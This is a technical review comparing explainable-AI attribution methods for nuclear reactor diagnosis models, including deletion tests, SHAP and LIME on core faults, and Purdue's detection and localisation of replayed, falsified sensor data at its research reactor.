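LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, does not compare two runs. It starts with the output itself, calls it "relevance", and passes it back through the layers so that each layer's total stays the same. A common version is the epsilon rule:

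Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, zᵢⱼ is the contribution it receives from neuron i in the layer below (activation times weight), and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions. If neuron j has a relevance of 0.9 and receives 2 from one neuron and 1 from another, those neurons get relevance scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The small number ε keeps the scores from becoming too large when the contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 2 and −1.9 and no ε, the scores would be 18 and −17.1. Setting ε to 0.1 halves both, but they then add up to only 0.45, so half of the original relevance is lost.

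The original LRP paper, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defines the method as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, with different results. A study that reports "LRP scores" therefore has to state which rule it used. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, the original rules without a stabilising term are equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, apart from a constant factor. An input of zero would then always score zero, however informative it was.

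DeepLIFT and LRP share another weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that these methods can produce different scores for two networks that give identical outputs for every input, because the scores depend on how each network arranges its calculation. Integrated gradients avoids this because it uses only the outputs and their slopes.

### How the deletion test works

A deletion test checks whether a model really depends on the inputs that a method ranks highest. KAERI's version has five steps:

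1. Choose a case that the model diagnoses correctly.
2. Calculate a score for every input with the method under test.
3. Sort the inputs from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Replace the highest-scoring input with a value meant to carry no information.
5. Run the model again and record the probability of the correct diagnosis.

The last two steps then repeat with the next input on the list, and the earlier replacements stay in place. If the method has found the inputs that matter, the probability should fall quickly.

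Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed the general form of the test for images. They summarised the curve as the average fall,

A = [ (p₀ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₁) + … + (p₀ − p_L) ] / (L + 1)

where p₀ is the original output, p₁ the output after one replacement, and L the number of replacements. They then averaged A over all the images. Suppose that three replacements in one method's order lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, while another method's order gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The first order has an A of 0.475 and the second 0.30, although both end at the same point. In the tests by Samek and colleagues, LRP did better than two older methods on all three image collections. On one collection, ranking pixels by their gradient was even worse than deleting them in random order.

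Samek and colleagues stressed that an explanation reflects how the classifier reaches its output and need not match human intuition. The main advantage of the deletion test for reactor models is that it does not depend on an engineer's judgment, since an engineer can find a physical reason for almost any ranking of inputs. But Sundararajan and colleagues had already rejected such tests because replacing inputs can produce data unlike anything in training. The output may then fall because the data are unusual rather than because the deleted inputs were important.

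### KAERI's comparison of four methods

*Study on Quantitative Comparison between Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) tested the four methods on a diagnosis model that Kim and Cho presented in 2022. The model is a plain network of five fully connected layers, which made the explanation methods easier to apply. Its 17,100 inputs are 19 signals, each recorded once a second for 900 seconds. Its possible diagnoses are steam generator tube ruptures of three sizes and main steam line breaks of two sizes. The data came from MARS, a South Korean code that simulates coolant and heat flow, and included various operator actions. The model diagnosed 91.6% of 20,000 test cases correctly.

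In 2021, Kim, Ryu and colleagues described what appears to be the same dataset in *Enhancing the Explainability of AI Models in Nuclear Power Plants*. The 900 seconds begin when the reactor trips. The signals include reactor power, the pressure, level and feedwater flow of both steam generators, pressurizer pressure and level, and whether each of the four coolant pumps is running. The team rescaled each signal so that its lowest value in the simulations became 0 and its highest became 1. For LRP, they used the epsilon rule in most layers, but at the input layer they used a rule that accounts for each input's lowest and highest values. This should prevent a zero input from always scoring zero.

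The four methods disagreed widely. For one case, the 2023 paper plots each method's scores for the subcooling margin (how far the coolant's temperature is below its boiling point) over the 900 seconds. The four curves have clearly different shapes, although the model, the case and the signal are the same.

The team then ran the deletion test on 500 correctly diagnosed cases, replacing up to 1,710 inputs, or 10% of the total. They ran it with each of four replacement values: a random number, zero, one, and the "inverse", 1 − x. For comparison, they also deleted inputs in random order. The results depended heavily on the replacement value, so the team needed a way to choose one without knowing which method was best.

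Their solution uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Reddy and colleagues applied to human errors. Given a completely uninformative input, a model with N classes should assign each class a probability of 1/N, which gives the highest possible entropy. For five classes, that is 20% each and an entropy of about 2.3 bits. The team therefore tested each kind of replacement by applying it to more and more inputs, until it had replaced all 17,100, and tracked the average entropy. They replaced the inputs in three orders that do not depend on any explanation method: random points, one whole signal at a time, and one 45-second stretch at a time. Only replacing inputs with zero raised the entropy in all three orders.

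When zeros replaced the deleted inputs, integrated gradients ranked first because it produced the fastest fall in the probability of the correct diagnosis. Random deletion with zeros had almost no effect. This partly answers the objection about strange data, because if scattered zeros alone disrupted the network, random deletion would have lowered the probability too. The answer is only partial because high-scoring inputs may lie close together in one signal, and a solid block of zeros could affect the network differently from the same number of scattered ones.

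Kim and colleagues recommend their procedure rather than integrated gradients itself, because another method may rank first with a different model or different data. They also point out that the test only ranks the methods it includes and cannot show that the top-ranked method's explanations are "valid or meaningful". They planned to add sanity checks, which test, for instance, whether the explanations change when the model's weights change.

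Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both need a baseline, and the paper does not state which one the team used. All zeros is a common choice. If the team used it, replacing inputs with zero in the test may have given integrated gradients an advantage, because integrated gradients had measured each input's importance against that same value. Gradient SHAP normally uses many baselines, so it may not have had this advantage.

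Zero may also represent an abnormal plant condition, even if it is neutral for the network. After the rescaling, a steam generator pressure of zero is the lowest pressure in any of the simulations, most likely caused by a severe steam line break. Replacing this signal with zeros could therefore make a tube rupture look like a steam line break, while a real steam line break might look almost unchanged. An average over all five classes would hide this difference. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) investigates this general problem, which earlier tests on time series had not covered.

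A longer article on the comparison appeared in *Progress in Nuclear Energy* in February 2025, according to IDEAL Lab (2025), a research group at Sejong University. In *Comparative Analysis of XAI Methods for Critical Parameter Identification and Feature Compression*, KAERI researchers Chae, Kim and Koo (2024) compared explanation methods for diagnosing abnormal events in a different reactor, a small modular one.

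### How far to trust a deletion ranking

The largest study of deletion tests for time series suggests that KAERI's caution was justified. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) tested 12 explanation methods with 23 ways of replacing the deleted values, on five types of network and five public datasets. The datasets covered engine faults, fetal heart recordings and semiconductor manufacturing, but not reactors.

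Their main criticism concerns tests that delete only from the top of the ranking. With a bad replacement value, the output can collapse after one or two deletions whatever the inputs are, which looks like an excellent result. Deleting from the bottom as well exposes this, because removing unimportant inputs should change little. It also reveals methods that rank the inputs backwards. Šimić and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the two curves:

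D = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × [(n − i + 1) / n]³

Mᵢ is the probability of the original class after i deletions from the top, Lᵢ is the probability after i deletions from the bottom, and n is the number of deletions. The cubed term gives the earliest deletions the most weight. They scale D so that its highest possible value is 1, and combine it with a measure of consistency, which is the share of cases in which D is positive minus the share in which it is negative. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

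KAERI's random order guards against some of these errors, but the team did not delete from the bottom of the ranking or report how much the results varied between cases. A method that worked very well for steam line breaks but poorly for tube ruptures could have had the best average result.

An invented example in the same study shows that the choice of replacement can change which method ranks first. When random noise replaces the inputs, integrated gradients ranks second with a score of 0.045, behind the top method's 0.049. When each series' own average replaces them, integrated gradients ranks first with 0.451, and the previous top method falls to third with 0.310. Šimić and colleagues recommend using several replacements and averaging each method's ranks, giving much more weight to replacements under which at least one method scored well.

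Šimić and colleagues found that the best replacement depended on the dataset, the type of network, the number of neighbouring points deleted at once and even the class. Zero was among their three best defaults, but this does not necessarily support KAERI's choice, because zero was a typical value in their data and an extreme one in KAERI's. Zero and the series average received identical scores in their detailed results, evidently because the data had an average of zero. For fully connected networks like KAERI's, the best replacement on average was the inverse, which had failed KAERI's entropy rule. Šimić and colleagues suspected that those networks had learned accidental patterns, but did not confirm it.

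The table gives the average rank of seven of the methods for two types of network common in reactor studies. Feature ablation replaces one part of the input at a time and records the change in the output.

| Method | Fully connected | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Input × gradient | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Feature ablation | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.5 | 5.7 |
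| LIME | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Random scores | 10.0 | 10.0 |

For fully connected networks, the top four methods are too close to separate, since their ranks varied by about one or two places between experiments. KAERI's result for integrated gradients is therefore plausible, but DeepLIFT could easily have ranked first on slightly different data. Feature ablation could be expected to do well because it performs almost the same operation as the test.

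The poor results for Kernel SHAP matter more for this field, because much of the work on autoencoders relies on it. Šimić and colleagues advise against using it on raw time series. But they ran it with the software's default settings, and it may have done poorly partly because it used too few samples. It also had to score every point in time separately, which gave it far more inputs than many reactor studies have.

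Medical research also suggests that a ranking of explanation methods may not hold on new data. *Signal or noise?* applied 12 methods to 90 convolutional networks that classify heart recordings and concluded that the methods "cannot be treated as interchangeable". In its deletion test, removing the inputs chosen by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions, affected the networks least. With 30% of the data removed, they still scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet in the study by Šimić and colleagues, Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods for convolutional networks, including on heart recordings.

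Engineers who want to use such a ranking would therefore need to repeat the test on their own model. They could include artificial test cases in which they know which inputs carry the information, as *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) does. For an autoencoder, they would also have to adapt the procedure, because the measures of Šimić and colleagues require a class probability between 0 and 1, and a reconstruction error has no upper limit.

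### Matching the scores to a known fault

The Ulsan study avoided replacement values altogether. Kim, Moon and Lee (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of eXplainable AI Techniques for Nuclear Reactor Core Anomalies*, simulated the core of an OPR-1000, a South Korean pressurized water reactor, with 225 detector signals from 45 fuel assemblies at five heights. They added random noise of up to 0.5% in either direction and simulated three faults:

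- A control rod is more than five steps, or about 9.5 cm, out of line with the others in its group.
- The coolant entering one quarter of the core differs in temperature from the rest by more than 0.6 °C.
- Someone has swapped the cables of two detector assemblies.

The team trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to distinguish faulty cores from normal ones. For two examples of each fault, they listed the signals that deviated most from the normal core and counted how many were among the 15 that SHAP (in its TreeSHAP form) and LIME each ranked highest. A cable swap affects only ten signals, five from each assembly.

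| Fault | Expected signals | Found by SHAP | Found by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rod 6 steps out of line | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Control rod 34 steps out of line | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Inlet temperature 1.0 °C off | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Inlet temperature 2.7 °C off | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| Detectors 3 and 8 swapped | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Detectors 3 and 7 swapped | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **80** | **57** | **34** |

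SHAP did better than LIME in every case, and its calculations took less than half a second for each type of fault, while LIME's took more than five and a half hours. Kim, Moon and Lee attribute LIME's weaker results to its assumption that the signals are independent, which fails because readings from neighbouring detectors in a core rise and fall together.

SHAP did worst on the mildest temperature fault, where it found six of the 15 expected signals. A random list of 15 signals would contain one of them on average, so six is still well above chance, while LIME's two is barely above it. A temperature difference affects the whole core slightly, and the largest deviation for this type of fault was 1.36%, compared with 16.87% for the control rod and 32.91% for the swapped cables. The deviations also varied little between detectors, with a standard deviation of 0.21%, less than the roughly 0.29%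 that noise alone would produce. Chance may therefore have determined which detectors were on the expected list, and some of SHAP's misses may not be errors. Even so, most of the signals on the list an operator would have received were not among the most affected.

These counts measure how well explanations match the disturbance in the plant, not how faithful they are to the model. A random forest does not need all 15 disturbed detectors to recognise a fault. If it used only three, a faithful explanation would identify only those three and score poorly. Šimić and colleagues make the same objection to scoring explanations against a list of known features, because a method should not lose points for correctly reporting that a model ignores some of them.

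In the swapped-cable test, detector 3 was one of the two swapped detectors in every simulated case, so the forest could have recognised the fault from that detector alone. Kim, Moon and Lee acknowledge this bias and use it to explain why LIME correctly picked all five of detector 3's signals. SHAP picked all ten signals from the two swapped detectors. A maintenance engineer would want to know both detectors, but the count doesn't measure how much the forest relied on the second one. The team could have checked this by restoring the second detector's five readings to normal and running the forest again.

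## Locating falsified signals at Purdue's research reactor (2024 to 2026)

Instruments correctly show the effects of a valve leak, but falsified data can make the crew's screen differ from what working instruments measure. A crew that knows only that something is wrong has reason to doubt every reading, whereas knowing which readings are false lets it rely on the rest. False data also make a good test of attribution, because the researchers know which signals a correct explanation should identify, and for which seconds.

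Most of this work comes from one group at Purdue University in Indiana. Its tests replace current readings with old ones. Each old reading is within normal limits and is wrong only in relation to the other signals, so a fixed-limit alarm does not respond. Vasili and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010, which showed recorded normal data to a facility's monitoring system during an attack. One established defence adds a small known disturbance to the control signals and checks that it reappears in the readings, but the disturbance makes control slightly less efficient. The Purdue systems only read the data, so they do not disturb the control signals.

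### An earlier test on a simulator

In *Anomaly Detection and Analysis in Nuclear Power Plants*, Chaudhary, Han and colleagues (2024) used Asherah, a simulated pressurized water reactor that the University of São Paulo developed for cybersecurity research with the International Atomic Energy Agency. They overrode one command in each of three runs, stopping a cooling pump, stopping a feedwater pump or opening the pressurizer spray valve. A bidirectional LSTM network, which reads a series forwards and backwards, predicted the next value of every signal from the previous ten. The software flagged an anomaly when the average squared error exceeded three times the largest error in training.

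The network flagged all three events immediately, before the simulated protection system shut the reactor down. The team applied SHAP at the first flag and again after the shutdown.

| Event | Time to shutdown | Leading signal at first | Leading signal after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condenser cooling pump stops | 3 s | Speed of that pump | Reactor power |
| Feedwater pump stops | 54 s | Flow through that pump | Reactor power |
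| Pressurizer spray valve opens | 18 s | Pressurizer pressure | Reactor power |

The first explanations point to the right part of the plant, while later ones point to the protection system's response. For the cooling pump, a display showing only the latest scores would have given the crew three seconds to see the useful ones. A control-room version should therefore keep the first explanation on the screen.

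The detector made no errors, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute to a small, noise-free dataset. Their test also doesn't address false readings, because the false commands actually stopped the pumps and opened the valve, and the instruments showed this correctly.

### A small reactor with digital instruments

Purdue's reactor, PUR-1, sits in a pool of water and produces at most 10 kilowatts of heat. Natural circulation of the pool water cools it, so it has no coolant pumps. Operators control it with two rods of borated steel, called SS1 and SS2, and a regulating rod of plain steel. It was the first reactor in the United States licensed to operate with fully digital instrumentation and control. Its records are real data, but much simpler than a power plant's.

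The group is interested in false data because of plans to run small reactors remotely or with few staff. An automatic controller acts on a false reading without anyone questioning it. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that Purdue's engineers have adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, for the first time in the United States.

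### Predicting one signal

The group's first system, which Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) presented in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, predicts only the neutron counts, a measure of reactor power. A GRU network takes in the last 30 seconds of eight signals and predicts the counts five seconds ahead. The eight signals are the counts, their rate of change, and the position and direction of movement of each of the three rods. The team trained the network on 60% of a dataset covering 200,000 seconds of normal operation from August 2022 to June 2023.

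For the tests, the researchers inserted readings from an earlier shutdown so that the reactor seemed to have shut down while it was still at high power. They falsified only the counts in one dataset, the counts and their rate of change in a second, and both of these plus the three rod positions in a third. They also tested the system on 11 genuine SCRAMs and nine fast power changes, none of which it was supposed to flag.

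With a simple threshold on the prediction error, the system classified 66% to 77% of the seconds in the falsified datasets correctly. This is a poor result, because the published figures imply that about a third of those seconds were false, so a detector that never raised a flag would have scored about 66%. The team then averaged the error over the last 5 and the last 60 seconds, with a separate threshold for each average. This raised accuracy to 93%, and the system wrongly flagged less than 1% of the seconds in normal operation, genuine SCRAMs and fast power changes.

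Even so, it missed about a fifth of the falsified seconds, mostly at the start, before the false counts had begun to fall. These figures all measure whether the system detected that something was wrong, not how well it identified the false signals. For that step, Dahm and colleagues used SHAP and a set of rules.

They used SHAP to divide the prediction error among the inputs. Their baseline was an unchanging reactor, in which the counts and rod positions keep their values from the first second of the 30-second window, and the rate of change and rod movements are zero. A signal's score is positive if its movement away from this baseline increased the error and negative if it reduced the error.

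On average, the falsified signals had negative scores and the genuine ones had scores near zero. If the false counts and their rate of change both come from the same earlier shutdown, the false rate helps the network predict the false counts, which lowers the error and gives the rate a negative score. A genuine rate signal shows steady power and doesn't help with that prediction.

SHAP therefore separates the signals that agree with the neutron counts from those that do not, but it does not show which group is false. In the last dataset, five false signals agreed with one another and only the three rod-movement signals were genuine, so an operator who trusted the majority would have believed the wrong group. Vasili and colleagues later made a similar criticism, that the system depends on one critical signal, which may itself be false. Dahm and colleagues report the SHAP scores as typical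 patterns and averages, so we cannot tell how often the scores would have led an operator to the right signals.

The rules are easier to interpret. They check three relations between signals:

- A rod's position should change only when its movement signal shows that it is moving, and in the same direction.
- The reported rate of change should match the rate calculated from the counts.
- The rate of change should not vary strongly over ten seconds in which no rod moves.

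The software confirms a violation only if it lasts for two consecutive readings. The table gives the share of flagged seconds that broke each rule.

| Data | Position and movement of rods | Counts and rate of change | Rate of change and rod movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Genuine SCRAMs, fast power changes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Counts false | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Counts and rate false | 0% | 0% | 24.5% |
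| Counts, rate and rod positions false | 94% | 0% | 24.5% |

When a rule is broken, the operator knows that at least one of two signals is wrong, and why. Comparing the counts with their rate of change detected the falsification every time when only the counts were false, but never when both came from the same old record. Writing the rules also requires knowledge of the particular reactor. Dahm and colleagues found some relations at PUR-1 too variable for a rule, such as the one between a rod movement and the small change in power that should follow it.

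### Rebuilding nine signals at once

Vasili and colleagues avoided the dependence on one signal by using an autoencoder, which rebuilds all of its inputs. Every second, it receives the last ten seconds of nine signals: three measures of reactor power (neutron counts, linear power and neutron flux), the positions of the three rods and their three movement signals. Its LSTM layers compress these 90 values into 32 numbers and then rebuild the 90 values from those.

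The team had recordings of 47 operating cycles, each lasting about an hour and a half from start-up to shutdown. They used 34 for training, ten for validation and three for testing. The autoencoder reconstructed signals from steady operation well, but its error rose sharply during start-up and shutdown. The team therefore trained it further on 20 recordings of SCRAMs, each about 800 seconds long, and used four more for validation.

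Their test was the reverse of the one by Dahm and colleagues. The reactor shut down, but some of the signals continued to show it at steady power. For 100 seconds from the start of the SCRAM, the team replaced these signals with a 20-second stretch of earlier readings, repeated five times. In the first of six versions, only the neutron counts were false. The team then added linear power, neutron flux, the regulating rod's position, SS1's position and SS2's position, one at a time. The three rod-movement signals stayed genuine in every version, so the data always contained a contradiction for the autoencoder to detect.

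#### Scores for blocks of time

Treating each of the 90 values as a separate player would be slow, and would spread the credit thinly over single seconds and hide the trend in each signal. WindowSHAP, which Nayebi and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats a block of consecutive readings from one signal as a single player. With five-second blocks, for example, the nine signals would make 18 players and 262,144 combinations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes such grouping as the main approach in earlier work on time series and compares eight ways of dividing a series into blocks.

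A larger block requires less computation but gives less information about timing. Franco de la Peña and colleagues found that with one player per device, as in ShaTS, computing time hardly changed as the window grew longer, while standard SHAP soon took more than a second per window.

Vasili and colleagues also saved computation by running WindowSHAP only on windows that the autoencoder had flagged. They averaged the scores in each window to get one score per signal for every second. Since this averaging removes the detail within the window, they could have treated each signal as one player from the start. The nine signals would give only 512 combinations, few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly.

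#### Why the average was the wrong baseline

The original WindowSHAP replaces an absent signal with its average over all the data. Vasili and colleagues rejected this because a SCRAM can begin at any power level, often far from the average, and the reactor would not suddenly jump back to that average. To see how this would worsen the scores, suppose the reactor was at 80% power, its long-run average is 40%, and the true power 30 seconds after a SCRAM is 2%. One false channel still shows 80%.

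| Channel | Reading | Change if the average replaces it | Change if the expected value replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 80% | −40 points | −78 points |
| Genuine | 2% | +38 points | 0 |

With the average as the baseline, the software changes the genuine reading almost as much as the false one, so the genuine channel can get a large score just because the reactor is not at average power. If the baseline is instead the value expected 30 seconds into a SCRAM, the genuine reading stays the same and scores zero. The team therefore set the baseline, second by second, to each signal's expected value during a SCRAM.

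The baseline that Dahm and colleagues used would have failed in this test. It represents a window in which nothing changes, and the false signals here hardly change, so they would have scored close to zero. Most of the score would have gone to the genuine signals, which show the rods going in. A baseline that works for a faked shutdown can be useless for a concealed one, and engineers setting up such a system have to choose the baseline before they know which they will face.

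### What the autoencoder and SHAP found

The next table gives the share of seconds that the autoencoder classified correctly at different thresholds for the reconstruction error.

| Threshold | Normal data | 1 false signal | 2 false signals | 6 false signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 98% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
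| 0.25 | 98% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

Vasili and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.15, which gives at least 96% accuracy in every dataset. Only about 100 of the 800 seconds in each falsified dataset were false, so even a detector that never raised a flag would have scored about 87.5%. At a threshold of 0.20, the result for one false signal is hardly better than that, so the choice of threshold matters most when a single signal is false. The team could see the results on falsified data when they chose the threshold, and they note that engineers would normally have only normal data. A threshold of 0.15 also flags 3% of normal seconds, which would be 108 seconds an hour if the same rate held in routine operation.

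The SHAP scores for the three measures of power rose from zero over the first 15 seconds, stayed roughly constant for about 80 seconds and fell back when the false data ended. The regulating rod's score took about 30 seconds to level off. The scores for SS1 and SS2 rose for almost the whole period, because the recorded positions of these rods change slowly even though the rods drop within seconds.

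In each of the six versions, the system's final set of false signals was correct. It identified 95% of the time during which the neutron counts were falsified, 96% for linear power, 97% for neutron flux and 99% for each of the three rod positions. These are the best localisation results on real reactor data so far. Unlike most studies of diagnosis models, this one checks the explanation against a known answer.

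### How far the result carries

SHAP identified no signal for about the first ten seconds, even though the autoencoder had already flagged an anomaly. Some delay is unavoidable because a false reading of 80% is still nearly correct just after a SCRAM. But ten of the 100 seconds is more than the 1% to 5% that the system reportedly missed. Each window reaches back ten seconds, so later windows probably supplied the missing results for the beginning. If so, the percentages describe the record after the event, not what a crew would have seen at the time.

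The system also kept marking the signals as false for about ten seconds after the false data ended, because a few high scores were enough to raise the average for a whole window. The percentages count only falsified time, so they leave out this error. With it included, roughly one in ten of the seconds marked as false were wrong. In a control room, the crew would distrust good readings for those ten seconds, which is a minor problem at PUR-1 but could matter more during a fast accident.

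Each signal's score fell as the number of false signals increased. Vasili and colleagues attribute this to the error being divided among more signals. Suppose the error to be explained is 0.30 with one false signal and 0.60 with six. The single signal would score about 0.30, and the six would score about 0.10 each. A display that marked every signal scoring above 0.15 would catch the single one and miss all six. Scores may also fall because the false signals all come from the same period of steady power, so the more of them there are, the better they fit together and the easier they are for the autoencoder to reconstruct.

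The six versions are also similar to one another. They all have the same scenario, duration and order in which signals become false, and each signal's result is identical in every version in which it appears. No version has only a false rod position. All 24 SCRAM recordings went into training and validation, so unless the team had another one, they built the tests on a SCRAM already used to train or validate the autoencoder.

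Vasili and colleagues take the repeating pattern in the scores as evidence that the false data were a replay and not some other fault, but they tested no other fault. A sensor stuck at its last value would produce much the same rise and plateau, without the small repeated fluctuations. The team says it did not set out to distinguish such cases in depth.

### Comparing each signal with its expected path

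To use the method, engineers must know how each signal should behave during a SCRAM. They could then simply subtract the expected value from the reading, without the autoencoder or SHAP. In the earlier example, the difference would be 78 points for the false channel and zero for the genuine one.

The published scores suggest that subtraction would have given almost the same result. They rise for 15 seconds because the true power takes about that long to fall, then level off because the difference between the false and expected readings stops changing. Subtraction would be no better at locating false signals in the first few seconds, but it would avoid two of the other problems. It needs no ten-second window, so it would stop marking a signal as soon as the reading was correct again, and the difference for one signal does not shrink when others are also false.

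SHAP might do better than subtraction when a genuine SCRAM departs slightly from the expected path. If the power falls two seconds later than usual, subtraction gives a large difference during the steep part of the fall. SHAP gives a signal a high score only if the difference also raises the autoencoder's error, and a small delay may not raise it much if the autoencoder was trained on many SCRAMs. SHAP would then avoid flagging healthy instruments. Vasili and colleagues did not compare the two methods, but they could do so with their existing recordings by counting how often each one marks a signal in a genuine SCRAM.

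The autoencoder is most useful outside a SCRAM, when operators raise and lower the power as they choose and there is no fixed path to compare with. It can still flag anomalies then, but SHAP no longer has the baseline that made its scores so clear. Vasili and colleagues limit their claim to systems with known expected behaviour. The software also needs a correct indication that a SCRAM is under way. If it used the SCRAM baseline when there was no SCRAM, the baseline would fall while the genuine signals stayed level, and the genuine signals would get the high scores.

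### Attention weights as an alternative

The group has also tried a method that needs no baseline. In their paper on radiation monitors, Vasili and colleagues added two attention mechanisms to an LSTM autoencoder. Attention lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. A small trained part of the network calculates a relevance score eₖ for each item k and converts the scores into weights:

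aₖ = exp(eₖ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)]

The weights are positive and add up to one. Six items with equal scores each get one-sixth, or about 0.17. If one item has a score of 1 and the others have 0, it gets a weight of 0.35 and the others each get 0.13. In this autoencoder, feature attention weights each signal, and time attention weights each signal at each second.

The six signals came from four radiation monitors and two neutron detectors. The team trained the autoencoder on ten operating cycles, about 50,000 seconds in all. For the tests, they took 300 seconds of normal readings and added a slow drift to one radiation monitor, a single spike to the same monitor, or spikes to all four monitors at overlapping times.

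For the drifting monitor, the feature weight rose and the time weight fell from its usual value of about 0.17 to about 0.145. For the single spike, the team reports 95% accuracy, with errors in the first three seconds and the last two. The replay study instead measured the share of falsified time correctly identified. By that measure the result would be 90%, since the errors covered five of the spike's 50 seconds.

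The weights were harder to read when several monitors were false. In one 20-second window, they did not follow the amount of false data:

| Monitor | Falsified part of the window | Feature weight |
|---|---|---|
| Water system | 20 s | 1.91 |
| Control area | about 10 s | 1.17 |
| Room air | 4 s | 1.62 |

The three monitors ranked above the genuine signals, but an operator who took the weights as a measure of how unreliable each monitor was would have put the last two in the wrong order. At another point, the pool monitor's reading was falsely high while the neutron counts were also high. The time weights stayed normal, so the false reading went unnoticed. Vasili and colleagues present the normal weights as a sign that the network has learned how radiation depends on power, which is probably right.

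Attention weights take almost no extra computation because the network produces them in the same run that rebuilds the signals, while SHAP has to run the network many times. But SHAP scores add up to the change in the error, whereas an attention weight shows only how the network combined its internal values, so a signal with a large weight may have little effect on the error. The network also applies attention to the compressed code, where information from all six signals is already mixed, so a weight assigned to one sensor may partly reflect another.

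The two weights move in opposite directions, which is a further reason for caution. The team explains that a faulty sensor needs more attention overall, while its individual readings are less useful for rebuilding the series. This is plausible, but it explains a pattern the team found in cases where it already knew which sensor was at fault. The meaning of a SHAP score's sign, by contrast, follows from the score's definition. A deletion test on the reconstruction error could show whether the attention weights are as trustworthy. The team has not compared the weights with SHAP, but it plans to try attention on false data like that used in the replay study.

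### Use in the reactor's digital twin

The group has since included a SHAP module in the reactor's digital twin, a set of models that runs alongside PUR-1 and tracks its state (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*). Data leave the reactor through a one-way link. The twin can send commands only to a separate test rig in the pool, which has its own small rod, so a wrong attribution cannot reach the reactor's control system.

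The twin must finish its work within one second to keep up with the reactor. Encrypted transmission takes about 0.39 seconds, which leaves 0.61 seconds for the models and the display. Theos and colleagues timed three of the twin's functions, which estimate the reactor's power, its neutron balance and the distribution of neutrons in the core. They do not report a time for the SHAP module, whose running time most concerned Vasili and colleagues.

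Theos and colleagues also found that models trained on past data become unreliable when the reactor operates outside the conditions in those data, so staff have to recheck them regularly and retrain them if necessary. The expected SCRAM path would need the same upkeep. If maintenance made a rod drive slower, for example, the rod's correct position readings would lag behind the expected path, and SHAP could mark them as false until someone updated the path.

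## Checking explanations against a model of the plant (2024 to 2026)

In the Purdue tests, the engineers used the expected SCRAM path, which they knew before they trained any network, as a baseline for calculating the scores. Engineers can also calculate the scores first and then compare them with a model of how water, steam and heat move through the plant. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, for a network that diagnoses abnormal events. Their software shows the operator only the components on a path along which the diagnosed event could spread.

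### Why raw scores can confuse an operator

A diagnosis model's evidence for one event depends on which other events it can diagnose, the training scenarios and the network's structure. Shin and colleagues argue that this evidence may not match the symptoms operators know from their procedures. An explanation that operators cannot follow may confuse them, and explanations alone may not create trust.

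Their example is a leak in the component cooling water system, which carries heat away from pumps and other equipment. On a map of the plant, the raw scores were highest around that system, but they also marked places with no clear connection to the leak. An operator looking for the source would have had several more places to check.

### From 391 signals to a plant map

The data came from 3KEYMASTER, a full simulator of a generic pressurized water reactor with two coolant loops. Shin and colleagues selected 391 signals from 30 systems and components and processed them in six steps:

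1. The software rescales each signal and places it in an image of 38 by 50 pixels, with signals from the same component next to each other. Some signals fill several pixels, because the image has 1,900.
2. A second image with the same layout holds the change in each signal over five seconds.
3. A convolutional network receives both images. Its filters cover three by three pixels at a time, so they respond to patterns among neighbouring signals.
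4. The network gives a probability for normal operation and for each of 15 abnormal events.
5. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the result back to the individual signals. The team keeps only the positive contributions and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.
6. A flow model of the plant determines which components appear on the display.

Step 5 already removes evidence against a diagnosis. For example, if a normal radiation reading in the steam counts against a tube leak, the operator will not see it among the scores. Shin and colleagues discard such evidence to spare operators conflicting information, but a crew that doubts a diagnosis would want to see it.

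### The flow model

The last step relies on multilevel flow modeling, which Morten Lind developed at the Technical University of Denmark. *Functional Modelling for Fault Diagnosis and its application for NPP* (Lind and Zhang, 2014) explains that such a model represents what each part of a plant is for. It treats a fault as a failure to meet a goal and does not calculate pressures or temperatures. The model is built from functions such as source, transport, storage, barrier and sink. Each function is normal, high or low, and simple rules connect them. For instance, if the flow into a tank is low, the level in the tank will tend to be low too.

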